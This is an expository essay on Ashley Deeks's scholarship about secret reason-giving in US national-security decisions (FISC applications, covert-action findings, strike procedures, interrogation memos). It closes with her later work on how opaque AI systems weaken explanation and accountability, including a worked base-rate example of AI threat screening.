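# Ashley Deeks's "Secret Reason-Giving" and the accountability of national-security AI

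## What secret reason-giving is, and who receives the reasons

Reason-giving means offering a justification along with a legal or policy decision. Judges and regulators in the United States must routinely do this, and they mostly do it in public. National security officials, however, often cannot publish their reasons for a covert operation or a wiretap without ruining it. In *Secret Reason-Giving*, published in the Yale Law Journal in January 2020, the law professor Ashley Deeks asked whether officials still give reasons in such cases, who receives them, and whether they do any good if the public never reads them.

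The public duty to give reasons has a firm basis in law. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, requires an agency to attach to each rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court also required agencies to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection" between the facts they found and the choice they made. Agencies must also address contrary evidence, and courts strike down decisions that lack an acceptable reason. Judges explain their own rulings partly so that the losing side knows why it lost and can decide whether to appeal, and so that a higher court has something to review.

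Both practices rest on the publicity principle, an idea going back to Immanuel Kant that political decisions must be able to withstand public debate. Before Deeks, many scholars took this to mean that officials must eventually publish their reasons. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, held that administrators owe complete, authentic and transparent reasons, but did not consider what they should do when a program is classified. Other writers assumed that national security officials cannot or should not give reasons. Deeks replies that these officials often give them in secret.

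Before entering academia, Deeks spent ten years in the State Department's legal office, including a posting as legal adviser at the embassy in Baghdad, according to the Miller Center's page on her later book, *The Double Black Box*. In 2021 and 2022, after the article was published, she served as deputy legal advisor to the National Security Council (NSC), the President's forum for security policy. According to the University of Virginia School of Law, where she teaches, the article began when Deeks told colleagues she wanted to write about artificial intelligence (AI) in secret decisions, and they asked how often officials had to give reasons for such decisions at all. She set out to answer that question before turning to AI, and the published article does not discuss AI.

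### What counts, and what the comparison is

Deeks limits her subject to fairly formal decisions, generally in writing, that other officials will rely on to run a program or take a position in court. Reason-giving means offering justifications with such a decision, whether because of a statute, an executive rule or informal habit. The reasons are secret if the government has classified them or if executive privilege (the President's claim to keep internal deliberations confidential) protects them.

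Deeks concentrates on written reasons, partly because declassified papers make them easier to find and partly because people who write down an argument know that others can come back to it. This method is sensible, but it skews her account because it mostly leaves out hurried, unwritten decisions, where the reasoning is probably thinnest.

The article also takes some secrecy for granted. Deeks assumes that even a democracy needs it, and sets aside the long argument over whether the US government classifies too much. Her comparison is between secret reasons and no reasons at all; public reasons, she grants, will almost always be better. So a critic who complains that a classified memorandum is a poor substitute for open debate has not yet disagreed with her. The real dispute is over whether the memorandum beats silence. (There is another dispute, over whether the matter had to be secret in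 the first place, but the article leaves that one alone.)

### Reasons given to courts

The clearest case is an application to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), where eleven federal judges take turns reviewing government requests for intelligence surveillance inside the United States. The government must show probable cause to believe that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using the phone line or other facility the government wants to monitor. If the request raises a legal issue new to the court, the government must add a memorandum of law. The judge can question the facts and the argument, and can refuse the request.

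A judge who refuses the government's request must write down each reason so that a three-judge court of review can examine it. In rare cases the Supreme Court may also review the matter. Certain congressional committees receive the FISC's significant interpretations of the law, and since 2015 the Director of National Intelligence has had to review such opinions for possible release. The person under surveillance cannot see the government's reasons.

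Ordinary federal courts also hear secret reasons. When someone challenges a freeze on their assets, the government may show the judge classified evidence privately, without the other side present. When the government claims that a lawsuit would expose state secrets and asks the judge to exclude evidence or end the case, the head of the department concerned must file a formal declaration. Sometimes the government also files a classified affidavit explaining what damage disclosure would do. In all these settings, the judge can test the government's reasons and need not take its claim of harm at face value.

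### Reasons given to Congress

Many statutes require the Executive (the President and the departments under him or her) to justify itself to Congress but allow it to do so in classified form. The rules on covert action are the most elaborate of Deeks's examples. In a covert action, the government tries to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad and intends to hide its role.

Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the President must first determine, in a written "finding", that a covert action is necessary to support identifiable foreign-policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to prepare a written finding, someone must record the decision as the President makes it, and the written finding must follow within 48 hours. The President must report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence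 committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins.

The President may shrink that audience. If extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests make it essential, the finding can go only to the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee and to the two party leaders in each chamber, plus any other congressional leaders the President chooses to include. These eight are known in Washington as the Gang of Eight, as the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) explains. Limiting notice in this way has a price:

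1. The President must supply a written statement of the reasons for the limit.
2. The other committee members must learn that a restricted notice exists, and must receive a general description of it.
3. Within 180 days the President must either open the finding to every committee member or send the eight leaders a new statement of why the limit is still essential.

Each new statement starts another 180-day period, so a restriction that lasts two years takes at least four renewals. The President can also act without prior notice, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and give reasons for the delay. The law does not say how many days that allows. Congress added the 180-day renewal in 2010, when it also began requiring written reasons for limited notice. Deeks traces those changes to "serious disputes" over how the Executive had been giving notice.

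These rules require more reasons for the secrecy than for the operation. The President must explain why most committee members should not be told about the action. The finding records a judgment that the action is necessary, and the agencies must give either committee the legal basis for it on request, subject to due regard for sensitive sources and methods. Under another provision of the U.S. Code, an intelligence activity can begin without the committees' approval. Congress as a whole has more power, since agencies may not spend money on an intelligence activity for which it has denied funds.

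Administrations also explain themselves in classified briefings that no statute requires. Deeks cites the Clinton administration's briefings to senators on sending troops to Bosnia, which changed at least one opponent's mind.

### Reasons that stay inside the Executive

Deeks focuses mostly on the reasons officials give one another, whether to superiors, to subordinates or to other agencies. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) illustrates most of these kinds of reason-giving. President Obama issued it as top-secret guidance for killing or capturing terrorist suspects outside the United States and outside areas of active hostilities.

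The agency that wanted to act first sent its reasons upward in an operational plan, which set out its objectives and the international legal basis for the action. If the plan allowed lethal force against anyone other than identified "high-value" terrorists, department heads and their deputies had to consider an explanation of why such attacks were necessary to achieve US policy objectives. An agency that nominated a particular person for killing had to prepare a profile that noted gaps in the intelligence and reports that contradicted it. After a strike, the agency had 48 hours to summarize in writing why it had judged that the operation met the criteria.

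Officials also gave reasons to their peers across the executive branch. The agency's general counsel reviewed each plan, and the NSC staff's legal adviser consulted lawyers elsewhere in government. Deputies from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the CIA and other bodies then weighed each nomination and were instructed to consider credible information that might cast doubt on it. If the department heads concerned were unanimous, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing after making sure that the President knew. No department head could block a strike alone, but if one objected and the agency persisted, the President decided. The President also decided if the target was a US person.

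Fewer reasons went from the President back down to the agencies. An NSC official sent them the President's decision in writing, with any conditions, but the procedures did not require the President's reasons. The guidance did include reasons for some of its own policy. Agencies were to prefer capture to killing because capture offers the best chance of useful intelligence. Deeks's example of a President justifying a particular decision to subordinates is from 1948, when Harry Truman refused the military's request for custody of nuclear weapons. Truman answered that nuclear weapons were in a class of their own and that, because the President had the final responsibility for using them, he wanted them to stay with him and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

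Officials also send legal arguments up and sideways within the Executive. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office whose opinions guide the rest of the Executive, sends classified opinions up to the White House. In 2011 several departments gave President Obama competing views on whether the War Powers Resolution required US forces to stop fighting in Libya after sixty days without congressional authorization, and he sided with the State Department and his White House Counsel. Sideways examples include Secretary of State Colin Powell's 2002 memorandum urging the National Security Advisor to present the case for treating the Taliban in line with the Third Geneva Convention. Deeks also points to a group of agency lawyers that the NSC convenes, and to a 2009 policy that requires agencies to justify state-secrets claims to the Justice Department.

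Deeks worked from declassified papers, leaks, the accounts of former officials and political science. She had to extrapolate for secret presidential directives, inferring that they probably contain reasons because public ones often do. She argues that the known cases are fairly representative, because officials seldom know in advance which decisions will become controversial and which papers will come out. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that officials wrote with unusual care in the famous cases, but a weaker one to the worry that a decision nobody justified on paper leaves little to declassify. Her evidence establishes that secret reason-giving exists and is widespread, but it can't show how often officials skip it. Deeks herself allows that the practice may not be systematic and may vary with an agency's culture.

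The strike rules have since changed several times. The first Trump administration replaced Obama's guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures* (2017). President Biden issued a new policy memorandum in October 2022, and President Trump rescinded it on January 30, 2025, and restored his first-term rules. A 2018 defense act requires the Executive to report yearly on its legal and policy frameworks for using force and to give "legal, factual, and policy justifications" for any changes. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which covers 2025, records that year's change in two sentences and gives no reason for it, though it does offer justifications for individual uses of force, such as the strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. The 2018 report had a classified annex, and members of Congress may have received a fuller explanation this time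 that the public cannot read.

### What each audience can do

Deeks treats the audience as central because officials shape their reasons for the people who will read them. The possible readers have very different powers.

| Audience | Power to overturn the decision | What else it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Yes, in the cases and applications before them | Demand fuller reasons |
| Congress | Yes, by statute or by denying funds | Press officials in briefings; lose trust in an agency |
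| Superiors | Yes | Think better or worse of the official |
| Subordinates | No | Carry out the decision willingly, or drag their feet |
| Peers in other agencies | Usually not alone | Object, argue back, withhold professional respect |
| Future administrations | Only later, by changing the policy | Criticize or publish the old reasoning |
| Foreign allies | No | Give or refuse military, intelligence or diplomatic help |
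| Notional public | No | Damage reputations if the reasons come out |

Among officials, peers may be the hardest to satisfy. They are often closer to the facts than a superior is, and rivalry between agencies gives them a motive to find fault. Allies have no authority over US decisions, but the United States often needs something from them. After the September 11 attacks, US officials gave NATO members classified reasons for blaming al-Qaeda to persuade them to invoke the alliance's collective-defense clause. Future administrations will inherit the files, so an administration that wants its policies to last has reason to leave a good argument for them, although the history of the strike rules suggests that successors sometimes replace policies readily.

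Deeks uses "notional public" to mean readers whom officials only imagine. Some are present-day readers who might learn of a decision through a leak. A former CIA lawyer told her of applying "the Washington Post test" to covert programs by asking how Americans would view them if they appeared in the newspaper. The notional public also includes future readers. Requests under the Freedom of Information Act can lead to the release of documents, as happened with Obama's strike guidance after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it. Under an executive order that Obama issued, most classified records are also automatically declassified after 25 years.

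Secret reasons come closest to satisfying the publicity principle when the official giving them imagines having to defend the decision in public debate. This is a version of Kant's test, since a decision can be able to withstand public debate even if the debate never takes place. But the official is also judging their own reasons, and may be lenient. Deeks calls the effect a "weak but real" reputational constraint, and expects officials to take less care over their reasons when they feel sure those reasons will stay hidden for years.

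### Trusting a stand-in

When the government freezes a person's assets on the basis of classified evidence, that person cannot challenge the evidence. A judge reads it instead, and the person has to trust the judge to evaluate it properly. Deeks calls this relationship "transitive trust". Similarly, when a congressional committee hears the case for a secret program, citizens rely on the committee to tell good reasons from bad ones.

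Secret reason-giving depends on how closely the courts and committees that receive the reasons resemble the public they stand in for. Deeks concedes that the resemblance is imperfect, because a court or committee may accept reasons that the public would reject. Judges may be most receptive to arguments that an action is legal, while the public may care more about whether it is right. A FISC judge asks whether the government has shown probable cause, so an application can succeed without addressing whether the government ought to be watching such people at all, which a citizen might ask.

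Congress represents a wider range of public views than a court does. Under the covert-action rules, however, the audience in Congress can shrink to the Gang of Eight, and the same eight people receive the renewed explanation of why the group must stay that small. When reasons never leave the Executive, no judge or legislator stands in for the public, and the best substitute Deeks can offer is a skeptical colleague from another agency.

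## How secret reasons are meant to restrain officials, and where they fail

Deeks argues that having to explain a decision to a colleague in a secret memorandum changes what officials decide, even though the colleague usually has no power to overturn the decision. Drawing on earlier scholars, she identifies five benefits of public reason-giving and asks how much of each remains when the reasons are secret.

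### The five benefits

An official who must justify a choice tends to spend longer on it, consult experts and imagine defending it to someone who disagrees. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they cannot find reasons that would stand up in public. The reasons must also appeal to something beyond the official's own interest. Most of this can happen in secret too. A decision memorandum often passes through several layers of an agency, and sometimes several agencies, and people at each stage can challenge or rewrite it. Deeks imagines a Secretary of State who decides in secret to move aid away from Pakistan. The offices that handle South Asia, migration and human rights will read the reasons, and their staff talk regularly to charities, companies and think tanks, so some outside opinion reaches the Secretary indirectly. Deeks also sees an advantage in secrecy, since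 experts know more about threats than the public does and have less need to seek popularity. But a small audience may screen out only the worst reasons, such as her example of a President who wants to invade an oil-rich country purely for personal enrichment.

Reasons also help people carry out a decision, and secrecy does little to prevent this, because those who must act can receive the reasons. The 9/11 Commission described how cabinet-level officials halted a CIA plan to take Osama bin Laden out of Afghanistan because they thought it put too many civilians at risk. An operative who knows the reason can look for a plan that is safer for civilians. An agency that loses a legal dispute will comply more willingly with a secret OLC opinion if it answers the agency's arguments. The armed forces expect fewer explanations, and a general need not give any to majors. Harry Truman predicted that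 Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would sit in the White House saying "Do This! Do That!" and nothing would happen.

The third benefit is that giving reasons constrains later decisions. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer pointed out that a reason is usually more general than the decision it supports, so giving one amounts to a provisional promise about similar cases. If a President declines to target a member of al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, because Congress's 2001 authorization of force does not cover the group, officials will expect the same answer about the next member. If the President then reverses course in secret, colleagues who remember the first case can demand an explanation, and a dissatisfied subordinate might leak the story, but Congress and the press cannot object to a change they don't know about. The constraint therefore depends on those colleagues, or at least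 their files, still being there when the second case comes up.

Public reasons can make an official more legitimate by showing respect for those affected and a commitment to the law. When the reasons are secret, an official who argues carefully still earns a good reputation inside the government, and perhaps a promotion, but the public cannot judge the argument. It can learn only that officials follow a process that requires them to give reasons. Deeks thinks this knowledge can increase public trust, but acknowledges that people disagree about how much the public will accept without seeing the reasons.

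Secrecy weakens accountability more than it weakens the other effects of giving reasons. Public reasons give courts, voters and critics something to assess, and some of them can punish the official or reverse the decision. Deeks accepts that secret reasons "will always fall short" of full accountability. Courts and congressional committees can still object to the reasons they receive, but officials within the Executive may tolerate poor ones, especially when a weakly reasoned decision comes from the President. The remaining check is a written record that might later become public. Deeks accounts for this weakness in her thesis by saying that the main aim of secret reason-giving is neither outside review nor transparency. Her introduction lists better decisions and operations, constraint and legitimacy as effects of secret reason-giving, but not accountability.

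### Why a secret reason might matter more than a public one

Deeks nevertheless argues that secret reasons may be comparatively more important to accountability than public ones. The two claims are compatible because the second is about how much worse things would be without the reasons. If an agency publishes a rule without reasons, someone will soon sue, and the public can attack the rule in the meantime. But outsiders may never learn that a President has secretly approved military aid to a foreign state without giving reasons. Statutes and executive orders also regulate secret decisions much less closely than public rulemaking, so a single added requirement can make more difference to secret decisions.

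Deeks also argues that presidents who rely on persuasion will probably do better in the long run. The political scientist Richard Neustadt held that persuasion is a president's most effective tool, while William Howell stressed how much modern presidents achieve by acting alone. George W. Bush told the journalist Bob Woodward that, as the commander, he did not need to explain why he said things. Deeks's examples of persuaders are Lincoln, both Roosevelts and Kennedy, but she praises them for winning over the country with speeches, which is weak evidence about the value of explaining a covert operation to a few subordinates.

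Deeks herself raises a larger difficulty, which is that secrecy hides bad reasons as well as missing ones. Because officials treat past reasons as precedent, a bad one can also shape later decisions. Deeks allows that poor secret reasons may do more harm than giving none. This is a serious concession, because her case rests on comparing secret reasons with none.

### The interrogation memos

After the September 11 attacks, OLC wrote secret opinions approving harsh interrogation techniques, and other officials relied on them for years. The opinions were formal, written and full of legal argument, so they count as secret reason-giving. In 2004 Jack Goldsmith, who had taken over OLC, decided to rescind them, and he later wrote that they showed an "unusual lack of care and sobriety in their legal analysis." Deeks cites Mary DeRosa, a former legal adviser to the NSC, and Mitt Regan, who blame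 the opinions' poor quality partly on a failure to consult all the agencies that knew the subject.

The episode gives Deeks some support, since Goldsmith could find fault with the reasoning only because his predecessors had written it down. But correcting it took a change of personnel, and outside pressure may have helped. Goldsmith told the Pentagon to stop relying on one of the opinions in December 2003, before any had leaked. He withdrew the best-known one in June 2004, just after it had reached the newspapers.

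In the meantime, the opinions restrained no one and gave interrogators an official assurance that their conduct was lawful. Without them, some interrogators might have refused to go ahead. A written justification can license an action as well as restrain it, and it is more useful as a license when its author has more authority.

### Objections and replies

Deeks suggests that the biggest criticism of secret reason-giving is that it restrains officials only weakly, because they can treat it as a formality. An official who classifies a document, for instance, must give a reason, but can satisfy the rule by citing a category such as "section 1.4(b)". Deeks calls this "multiple choice" reason-giving and doubts that it improves decisions. In response to the criticism, she looks to readers who are free and motivated to object, such as lawyers from a rival agency. She concedes that the criticism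 holds where readers feel unable to object or all think alike.

The Justice Department's 2009 policy on the state secrets privilege required much more. To keep evidence out of court, an agency had to send the department a detailed declaration based on personal knowledge. The declaration had to describe the information, the significant harm that disclosure would cause and why disclosure was likely to cause it. The department adopted the policy after critics accused the government of using the privilege to hide illegal or misguided decisions and members of Congress introduced bills to limit it.

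Christina Wells, a law professor, thought such a policy might have created "explanatory accountability", in which officials expect to justify their decisions or face consequences, but concluded that it would probably deliver little because officials didn't have to explain themselves to anyone outside the Executive. Deeks replies that giving reasons internally has other benefits and creates some accountability, and that later administrations will find the requirement politically hard to drop. Both may be right. An agency that must explain a likely harm in detail may abandon a flimsy claim, but if the agency and the Justice Department both want to avoid embarrassment, neither has much reason to stop the other. Outside pressure also helped produce the policy, which supports Wells's view.

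Another objection is that secret reason-giving offers the public false comfort. An administration can announce that its agencies debate everything rigorously, and nobody outside can check. Deeks points to former officials who report that people inside government take the practice seriously. They include DeRosa and Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations. Their accounts are useful evidence, but they are describing a system they helped to run.

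Officials may also write down reasons that are not their real ones. Legal realists, who doubt that legal reasoning drives decisions, have long argued that official reasons disguise political choices. Deeks grants that reason-giving cannot cure improper motives. The best reply, drawn from her point about constraint, is that even an insincere reason can bind an official, because colleagues will hold the official to it next time. The political theorist Jon Elster described a similar effect, the "civilizing force of hypocrisy," in which people who must offer acceptable reasons sometimes adjust their demands to fit those reasons. But a false reason does not constrain an official if it is flexible enough to justify whatever the official wants to do next.

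Critics also object that giving reasons causes delay. Deeks answers that national security decisions are rarely too urgent for officials to write down their reasons. Even after September 11, the government took several weeks to begin operations against al-Qaeda and the Taliban. She would consider an exception for self-defense against a serious, ongoing attack whose source is undisputed.

A harder version of this objection is that requiring the NSC Lawyers Group to agree on reasons might block an operation that all its members thought lawful. President George H. W. Bush's administration created the group to review proposed covert actions, and its members later included lawyers from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The lawyers sometimes agreed that an action was lawful but disagreed about why. Rebecca Ingber, a legal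 scholar, has described how such disagreements push the group toward the simplest statement that every member can accept. Oona Hathaway, also a legal scholar, warns that conclusions reached this way may lack firm legal grounds, with each agency holding a different theory.

Deeks raises one possible answer, that the group need only agree on the result. That lets the government act but loses the third benefit, because without an agreed reason, officials have nothing to compare the next case with.

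Some officials object to giving reasons because reasons create precedent. Threats change, and a government that has committed to one rationale may find it awkward to adopt another, particularly in court. Deeks answers that courts often defer to the Executive on national security or avoid such cases, so the litigation risk may be modest. Changing rationales would still be awkward within government, but Deeks wants reason-giving to constrain officials in this way.

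### What the experiments show

Deeks's case depends partly on whether people reason better when they expect someone to read their reasons. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work Deeks cites, found that people who must answer to an audience whose views they do not know tend to criticize their own reasoning in advance. People who know the audience's views tend to shift their reasons toward those views. This is a problem for secret reason-giving, because an official proposing a covert action may be writing for a few other officials whose opinions are already familiar. Tetlock's findings suggest that the notional public is a better audience, since nobody knows what readers will think in 25 years, but those readers are also the easiest for officials to ignore.

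In *Bureaucratic Reasoning*, the Cornell law professor Edward Stiglitz tested whether having to give reasons makes people less likely to abuse a position of trust. He found that it did, strongly, but mainly when someone checked whether the reasons were reasonable. One experiment resembled the "dictator game", in which one player decides how much money to share with another. Players who had to explain themselves gave their partners more.

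Deeks goes further and writes that giving a reason improves a decision even with no audience. She cites an unpublished version of Stiglitz's paper for the idea that reasons help even when nothing checks their quality. His experiments better support a narrower point she makes elsewhere, that people give their most careful reasons when they expect a review. Among the audiences she lists, the experiments are much stronger evidence for giving reasons to a judge, or to a superior who can send the memorandum back, than for giving them to subordinates, who must usually obey anyway.

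Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, later tested the effect of requiring reasons outside the laboratory. He studied 8(a), a US government program that directs contracts to small businesses owned by disadvantaged people. From March 2011, officials had to publicly justify awarding an 8(a) contract without competition if it was worth more than $20 million. Smaller contracts needed no justification. Stiglitz compared how competition changed for the two groups, using data on about 2,500 new contracts. The requirement raised the probability of competition by 25 percentage points in the simplest analysis, and by 31 to 35 points once he allowed for differences between years, agencies and firms.

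The requirement also had drawbacks. The number of large contracts fell by roughly half relative to small ones, and firms in the Washington area won a larger share while firms owned by tribal entities won a smaller one. Stiglitz suggests that Washington firms may have had easier access to lawyers who knew how to meet the new demands. The final version of *Empty Reasons?* (2025) also reports that sophisticated parties sorted their contracts around the $20 million threshold. Stiglitz takes this as further evidence that the requirement mattered, and it also suggests that some people will reshape a decision to avoid having to explain it.

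These are large effects on real officials, but their reasons were public, and someone else had to approve them. The design does resemble one secret requirement, because officials had to explain only departures from the rule of open competition, much as a President must explain a decision to tell only eight members of Congress about a covert action. It is still unclear whether having to give a classified explanation would discourage departures as strongly.

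In the experiments in *Reasoning Dividends*, Stiglitz (2022) also found that both the decision and the procedure behind it increased observers' trust. This supports Deeks's hope that the public will think better of secret decisions if it knows officials must justify them. It also strengthens the worry about false comfort, because an administration could gain trust by advertising a procedure it follows badly.

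### When an auditor checked the secret reasons

Applications to the FISC offer a rare chance to compare secret reasons with the facts behind them. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Judges had approved the original application and all three renewals. Among other omissions, the FBI had not told them that Page had earlier given another US agency information about contacts with Russian intelligence officers.

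The inspector general then examined whether the problems extended beyond one politically charged case. FBI rules require agents to keep a file of documents supporting each factual claim in an application. In March 2020 the inspector general reported on a sample of 29 applications. The FBI could not find the file for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported claims, averaging about 20 per application. A fuller audit in September 2021 found more than 400 failures to follow the rules in the same 29 cases, and at least 183 missing or incomplete files among more than 7,000 applications. Many of the mistakes were small. The Justice Department reported 209 errors in the sample to the court and judged four of them material.

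The audits expose a weakness that Deeks's argument does not fully address. The FISC can refuse a request, but its judges mostly depended on the government for their facts, and Page had no lawyer there to point out what the FBI had omitted. An audience that can refuse a request still needs a way to learn what the official left out. But the auditors could find the errors because the FBI had to write down its claims and keep evidence for them, which supports Deeks's argument.

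Few other secret decisions have undergone such an audit, and relying on leaked and declassified cases could skew the picture either way. Deeks thinks poorly reasoned decisions are more likely to leak, which would make secret reason-giving look worse than it is. But officials choose much of what to declassify, and they have an interest in releasing papers that make them look careful.

### The 2020 dispute over briefings

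A few months after the article appeared, Deeks applied its argument to a current dispute. In late August 2020, news broke that the Director of National Intelligence, John Ratcliffe, would cut back in-person briefings to Congress about election security and send written updates instead. Although Deeks generally preferred written reasons to spoken ones in the earlier article, she called the change troubling in *The Importance of Giving Reasons (Even in Secret)* (Deeks, 2020).

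Deeks objected that written updates would let the director decide how much to explain. In a briefing, members of Congress can ask follow-up questions and press officials for reasons they did not plan to give. She acknowledged that the new policy would restrict reason-giving without ending it. She doubted that the administration would change its mind on principle and urged Congress to push back harder, as some members had already begun to do.

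## What changes when the decision rests on an opaque AI system

Deeks was writing about opaque algorithms and secret reasons at the same time. Deeks posted a draft of the Yale article in September 2019. The Columbia Law Review published Deeks's *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that November, two months before the final Yale version came out. A footnote in the Columbia essay cites the draft for the point that judges in national security cases often have to decide which classified explanations are good enough.

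### Explanations for judges

The Columbia essay is about machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in large amounts of data and adjusts its own settings to improve its predictions, rather than following rules written out by programmers. As a result, even its designers may be unable to say how it reached a particular result. Deeks argued that judges should demand explanations when such results matter to a case, and that they should work out what counts as a good explanation one case at a time, as common-law courts do.

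Deeks applied this to two settings, agency rulemaking and criminal sentencing. An agency might base a rule on an algorithm's prediction, such as a chemical's effect on health. It would still have to show the "rational connection" that *State Farm* requires, and a court might want to know what data and type of model the agency used, how often the model was wrong and perhaps how it worked. In criminal sentencing, the judges themselves use the algorithms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin defendant objected that he could not check the accuracy of COMPAS, a commercial tool that had rated him likely to reoffend. The state's supreme court upheld his sentence but required future reports to include a warning to judges about the tool's limits. One justice wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem".

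Deeks distinguished several kinds of explanation. Some models are simple enough for people to follow directly, though she noted that they tend to be less accurate. For other models, a "model-centric" explanation describes the whole system, including its purpose, its training data and how it performed on new cases. A "subject-centric" explanation covers one person's result. It might use a counterfactual to show whether the system would still have rated a defendant high-risk if he had been ten years older or had one fewer arrest. Neither kind reveals the system's internal reasoning. Researchers can get closer to that by building a simpler "surrogate" model that imitates the original. One team built a decision tree that closely copied a black-box model's predictions of diabetes risk, which let them see how much weight factors such as cholesterol carried.

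At the end of the essay, Deeks listed other cases judges might face. They included challenges to asset freezes that rest on algorithmic recommendations, and FISC applications that rely on predictions about who is a foreign agent. In both settings, the government can already give a judge its reasons in secret.

### The double black box

In a 2024 essay for the website Just Security, Deeks described national security decisions as already inside a black box, because classification hides them from the public and often from Congress. When officials rely on an AI system they cannot explain, there is a second black box inside the first, and even the people making the decision cannot fully understand it. The Defense Department, for instance, uses AI to pick out threatening activity, and ultimately potential targets, from thousands of hours of drone footage.

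How much the outer box of secrecy hides depends on what a person is cleared to see. In a July 2025 interview on the Lawfare podcast, Deeks pointed out that a Justice Department lawyer with clearance for a case about nuclear secrets may know nothing about a counterterrorism operation. Her book assumes that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as good as people at nearly all mental tasks, is not imminent. When the interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, questioned that assumption, Deeks replied that such systems would probably make the problem worse, because the agencies controlling them would gain power while courts were left out.

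The Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an extract from the book, comes closest to the subject of the Yale article. Deeks writes there that the government already faces few requirements to give reasons for national security decisions, and that AI makes reasons harder to obtain because the systems do not readily show how they reached a result. The extract does not mention "Secret Reason-Giving", so the link between the two arguments is an inference, though shared vocabulary supports it. The Yale article calls Congress a "surrogate" for the public. Deeks applied the word to a wider group in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) and uses it again in the book.

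### Following a reason through the government

Suppose an analyst concludes that a man is carrying messages for a terrorist group. In the Yale article, Deeks explains that analysts share the reasoning behind such judgments so that others can look for flaws in it. The analyst can point to the man's calls and travel, and a colleague can suggest an innocent explanation. If the judgment comes from an AI system's risk score, the analyst can report the score and describe the man's file but may not know which parts of the file produced the score. The analyst could easily pick out the most suspicious facts and present them as the reason. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendation too readily, which researchers call automation bias.

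The analyst's conclusion then goes to a lawyer, who must decide whether the agency may act on it. In the book extract, Deeks says lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially one that a contractor built, so they may miss that the government collected some of that data without a required warrant. They may also be unable to tell which factors the system used, or whether a law that assumes a human will make a judgment allows an AI system to make it instead.

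Engineers will already have made some of the legal choices. Deeks described to Rozenshtein an experiment by Lisa Shay and colleagues, who asked 52 programmers to write software that would enforce a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets for the same driving data. The programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted and whether bad weather mattered. Rules for choosing military targets leave much more to judgment than a speed limit does.

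Senior officials may know less about the technology than the people who bring them a recommendation. Staff of the National Security Commission on AI found that many officials freely admitted they did not understand basic AI concepts. Deeks warns that fewer people will be able to judge a system's quality, which increases the risk of groupthink. This weakens perhaps the best internal check described in the Yale article, a skeptical colleague from another agency. A State Department official who knows the region can dispute an analyst's reading of a man's travel, but may have no way to dispute an AI system's score. Deeks also hypothesizes that power will shift toward the Defense Department and the CIA and away from agencies that use AI less.

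Congress may not learn enough about AI's role in a decision to ask questions about it. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a Lawfare review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) highlights Deeks's point that legislators may not know whether officials used AI to produce an important intelligence report, or whether an autonomous system contributed to civilian deaths. They may then overlook incidents that deserve investigation. If they hold a hearing, the official who testifies may only be able to tell them how often the system makes mistakes.

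Even when everyone knows that something went wrong, it may be hard to say who was responsible. After a secret drone strike kills civilians, outsiders may not know whether the military or the CIA carried it out. When AI is involved, the developers, the people who supplied the data and the officials who relied on the result may also share responsibility. Deeks calls this "double unaccountability".

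A recent immigration policy shows how little explanation the people affected can receive. Pamuk recounts in *Beyond Transparency* that the State Department announced in March 2025 that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media and would revoke the visas of those who appeared to support terrorist groups. News reports counted 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The department first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It did not show the students the evidence or explain how it was using AI. Citing a statute like this resembles the "multiple choice" reason-giving that Deeks criticized in 2020. Officials could still have described the policy and shown students the posts in question, so the AI tool's opacity was not the main obstacle to explanation.

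### A reason to trust a system and a reason to act

A good system does not automatically give an agency a good reason to act against someone. Suppose the agency screens 100,000 people, of whom 100 are real threats. The system catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
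| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

An official could truthfully tell a congressional committee that the system catches 99% of threats and classifies 95% of people correctly. But only 99 of the 5,094 people it flags, about 2%, are threats. There are so many harmless people that even a 5% error rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

The system is still useful, since about one in 51 of the people it flags is a threat, compared with one in 1,000 of everyone screened. That is a good reason for analysts to look more closely at the people flagged, but a poor reason to detain any one of them. With a second system that had the same error rates, only about 28% of the people flagged by both would be threats, even if the two systems made their mistakes independently. Systems that learned from similar data would probably share some mistakes, which would make the figure lower.

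Deeks's 2019 categories fit the distinction between evaluating a system and deciding about one person. A model-centric explanation can help a committee decide whether the agency should use the system at all, but a judge considering surveillance of one person needs to know about that person. A counterfactual would help a little. It might show, for instance, that the system would not have flagged the man if he had not made two trips abroad. But that only identifies which fact affected the score, and someone still has to show that the trips are evidence of wrongdoing.

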